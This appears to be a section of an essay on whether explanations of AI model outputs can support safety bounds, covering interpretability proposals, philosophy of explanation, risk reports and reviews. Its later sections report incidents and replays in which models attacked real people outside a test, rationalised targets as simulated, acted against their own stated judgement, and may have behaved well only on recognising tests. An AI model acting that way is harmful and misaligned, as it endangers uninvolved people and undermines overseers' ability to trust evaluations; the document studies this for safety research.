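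There are two ways to avoid having to show that nothing outside the explanation affects the output. One is a compact proof, which assumes the worst about whatever is unexplained, but so far such proofs exist only for very small networks. The other is to build the model so that nothing else can affect the output. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of concepts chosen by experts, then computes its answer from those scores alone. One such model grades arthritis in knee X-rays using signs such as bone spurs, and the X-ray can affect the grade only through the scores.

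But an ordinary network still computes the scores, and nobody has explained how it would respond to an X-ray from a different machine, so the design has moved the uncertainty to an earlier step. Lee and colleagues add that concepts chosen by experts don't transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets.

### Whether future inputs belong to the class

A class such as "requests for help with making poison" has no clear boundary. Someone could ask for the same information in the form of a chemistry exercise or a scene in a novel.

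A developer can sometimes ensure that a model handles only inputs covered by a proof by rejecting all others. For example, if a proof covers all images within a certain distance of some known images, software can measure each new image's distance and send those outside the range to a person. This works best for narrow systems whose inputs are nearly all alike. Because verifiers can handle only small regions, a person might have to look at almost every image.

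For a chatbot, the developer would need another model to decide which requests belong to the class, and that model also makes mistakes. If 2% of the requests it accepts don't belong, the bound can't be lower than 2% without further evidence about how the chatbot handles those requests. The developer also has to start again whenever training changes the chatbot.

### Explanation and prediction in philosophy

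Philosophers have argued for decades about whether explaining one event lets us predict others. Carl Hempel thought that explanation and prediction have the same structure. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), he and Paul Oppenheim describe an explanation as an argument that derives an event from general laws and particular conditions. For example, a rod grew longer because it was made of metal, someone heated it, and all metals expand when heated. Anyone who knew those three facts beforehand could have used the same argument to predict the change.

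If Hempel is right, a full explanation of one output would help to predict others, because it would contain a law that covers them. Explanations of single outputs usually leave the law out. For example, "the harmful-request feature caused this refusal" describes one event without claiming that the model refuses whenever the feature is active. Researchers would need evidence from many inputs to establish that law.

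In 1959, Michael Scriven gave a well-known counterexample to the claim that whatever explains an event could also have been used to predict it. Paresis is a form of paralysis that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, so the syphilis seems to explain why a patient has it. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only about the infection should have predicted that the patient wouldn't either. Hempel replied that the infection doesn't fully explain the paresis, just as buying a ticket doesn't fully explain winning a lottery. On either view, a cause can account for an output after the fact without making that output likely on the next input.

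Something can also predict a behaviour without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. Similarly, the sign-matching heads in the bracket models predicted a rule that they did not help carry out.

Reasoning from a single case sometimes works. Biderman and colleagues recall that in 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 cm long and predicted that there must be a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar. Over four decades later, someone discovered such a moth. Darwin could make this prediction from one flower because he already knew much about how orchids reproduce. He was also predicting that something exists, which a single moth can confirm, whereas no single observation can confirm a bound, because a bound states that exceptions are rare or don't exist.

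In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel asks when knowledge of a mechanism in one population supports a conclusion about another. He calls the difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good guide to humans, a toxicologist has to know that the two are alike in the relevant ways. But if finding that out requires knowing how the toxin affects humans, the experiments on rats are unnecessary.

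Steel's solution is to compare the two mechanisms only at the steps where they are likely to differ. For example, the mould toxin aflatoxin causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant to it. Toxicologists can compare how rats, mice and humans process the toxin without waiting to see which of them develop cancer. Comparing a later step is enough if any difference at earlier steps would show up there.

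Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison inside a language model, but they had to run the model on the new prompt. Running a model on one more prompt takes little compute and is usually safe, unlike giving people a toxin, so extrapolation is useful only for inputs that testers can't obtain or that are too rare to turn up in tests. For those inputs, it is also hard to say at which steps the mechanism might differ. Steel's method is also best suited to qualitative conclusions, such as that aflatoxin causes cancer in humans, whereas a limit on how often a model fails is quantitative.

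### Hopes for a complete check

Some researchers have proposed seeking a guarantee without starting from individual outputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues suggest listing all of a model's features. They would like to be confident that a model will never, for example, deliberately deceive someone. Testers can't try every situation, but a model has a limited number of features, so they could check them all if they had a complete list. In terms of the four premises, a complete list would address the worry that something outside the explanation changes the output, because the list would leave nothing out.

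The proposal depends on the list being complete. Sparse autoencoders fail to find some features, which Olah compared to dark matter in 2024 and treated as one of the main obstacles ahead. Anthropic's interpretability team, which Olah helped to found, has since moved away from trying to understand models completely, according to Lindsey's 2026 update on the team's priorities.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes seeking guarantees through proof rather than inferring them from explained outputs. The approach has three components: a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and co-authors argue that testing can't provide the assurance that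 safety-critical systems need, because tests cover only some situations. A verifier might not need an explanation of the system's outputs at all.

They do need an accurate world model. If the model leaves out something that happens in reality, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. This requirement is a more demanding form of the premise about future inputs, because the world model has to cover the consequences of the outputs as well as the inputs. In an interview with the *Guardian* in January 2026, Dalrymple said that the science needed to make advanced systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that controlling and limiting the harm was the next best thing.

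### Arguments for modest use

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues against the idea of listing features because a feature isn't dangerous or safe by itself, just as single atoms reveal little about whether a substance made from them is poisonous. A model might use a feature that represents guns to threaten someone or to refuse to do so.

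If the danger lies in combinations of features, there are soon too many to check. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs. Most pairs never matter, but ruling them out requires knowing how the features interact, which can't be learned from a list of features alone. In a later review of the post, Segerie wrote that some of its claims had become incorrect and that progress on sparse autoencoders, among other things, had made interpretability look more feasible, but still stood by its view of what safety researchers should prioritise.

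Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of models, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools make errors of unknown size, and that researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing to check them against. When a search for deception finds nothing, they can't tell whether there was nothing to find. Nanda still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several, since methods that look only at outputs have weaknesses too. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer models and would work on more practical problems, measuring progress with tasks that have checkable results.

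In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to brains and the weather, which nobody can reduce to a short account of how each part behaves. They suggest that a model that could be summarised so briefly would not have needed so many parameters. They also point out that years of work and investment in mechanistic interpretability have produced few practical results, and they would rather study broad patterns of activity across a whole network.

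The comparison with weather is a better argument against complete explanations than against bounds. Engineers can limit how much a complex system does without understanding it, for example by putting a fuse in an electrical circuit. Studying broad patterns still depends on the four premises. A pattern that signals dishonesty in the texts researchers have tried might not do so in others. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this problem with directions in BERT.

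Neither these critics nor the supporters of a complete check claim that explaining a sample of outputs already supports a guarantee. The two groups disagree about whether complete understanding is achievable and how useful partial understanding is in the meantime.

### What a real risk assessment relies on

AI companies have to make decisions before anyone settles these arguments. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no established methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to limit the risk with confidence even over months.

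The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that the developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each of these alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

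Combining several weak pieces of evidence is reasonable if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two assessments would each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time, but if they share a blind spot, both will miss it 20% of the time. A model that recognises tests could create such a blind spot, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its case that this may be more common than it believes. Another limitation it lists is that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than expected, which would undermine any inference from the contexts researchers have already examined.

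METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

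The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions while the company checked it. They think the risk is low mainly because of what the models can't yet do. This reason will weaken as models improve, and it doesn't depend on knowing why the models behaved well in the cases researchers examined.

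After Claude models acted against real outside systems during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not revealed the risk of misalignment this severe. It also investigated why one of the models had reasoned in a biased way, but could not find a single root cause. After this long investigation, part of Anthropic's remedy was to add tests aimed directly at the behaviour.

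### Replays of an incident

Researchers had an unusual chance to check a model's self-explanation against its behaviour after a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In its reasoning, the model had described these people as simulated characters in the exercise.

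If that belief explains the attack, the model should hold back when it has good evidence that the people are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the task from just before the attack, in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, models work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real, unrelated person. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or separately asked it about the target and the limits of the task.

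The answers changed as expected, and with about four edits, most of them stated that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But the model still attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%).

The model's stated judgement was therefore a very poor predictor of its actions. There are at least two possible reasons. The belief that the target was simulated may never have controlled the action, in which case the original self-explanation was false. Or the belief may have mattered, but the model formed it differently while working on the task than when answering a direct question. In some replays, the model still described the target as simulated despite clear statements to the contrary.

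Järviniemi and colleagues favour what they call motivated reasoning as the explanation, meaning that the model's reasoning tends towards whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. As evidence, they found 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the target was real, and every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that it was simulated. For instance, the model took signs that someone used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the person was an AI. They describe their evidence about the underlying cause as fairly indirect, because they lack information about how the model was trained.

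Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the target was real. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm, so many runs contained no stated judgement to read.

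The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model attempted the final step of an attack on someone outside the task, and the main reason given in its written reasoning when it stopped before that step.

| Model | Attempted the final step | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
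| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models of this kind might act more often where an attack is easier. The explanations are useful here because the rates alone would not have suggested this forecast about a new kind of input. It is only a forecast, though, because it relies on what the models wrote about themselves, which the researchers say they don't know how to verify.

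The reassuring reason is also open to doubt. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. The later Claude models attacked far less, but their reasoning mentioned a possible test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. If Opus 5.5 didn't attack because it recognised a test, its 0% attack rate applies only to situations that look like tests.
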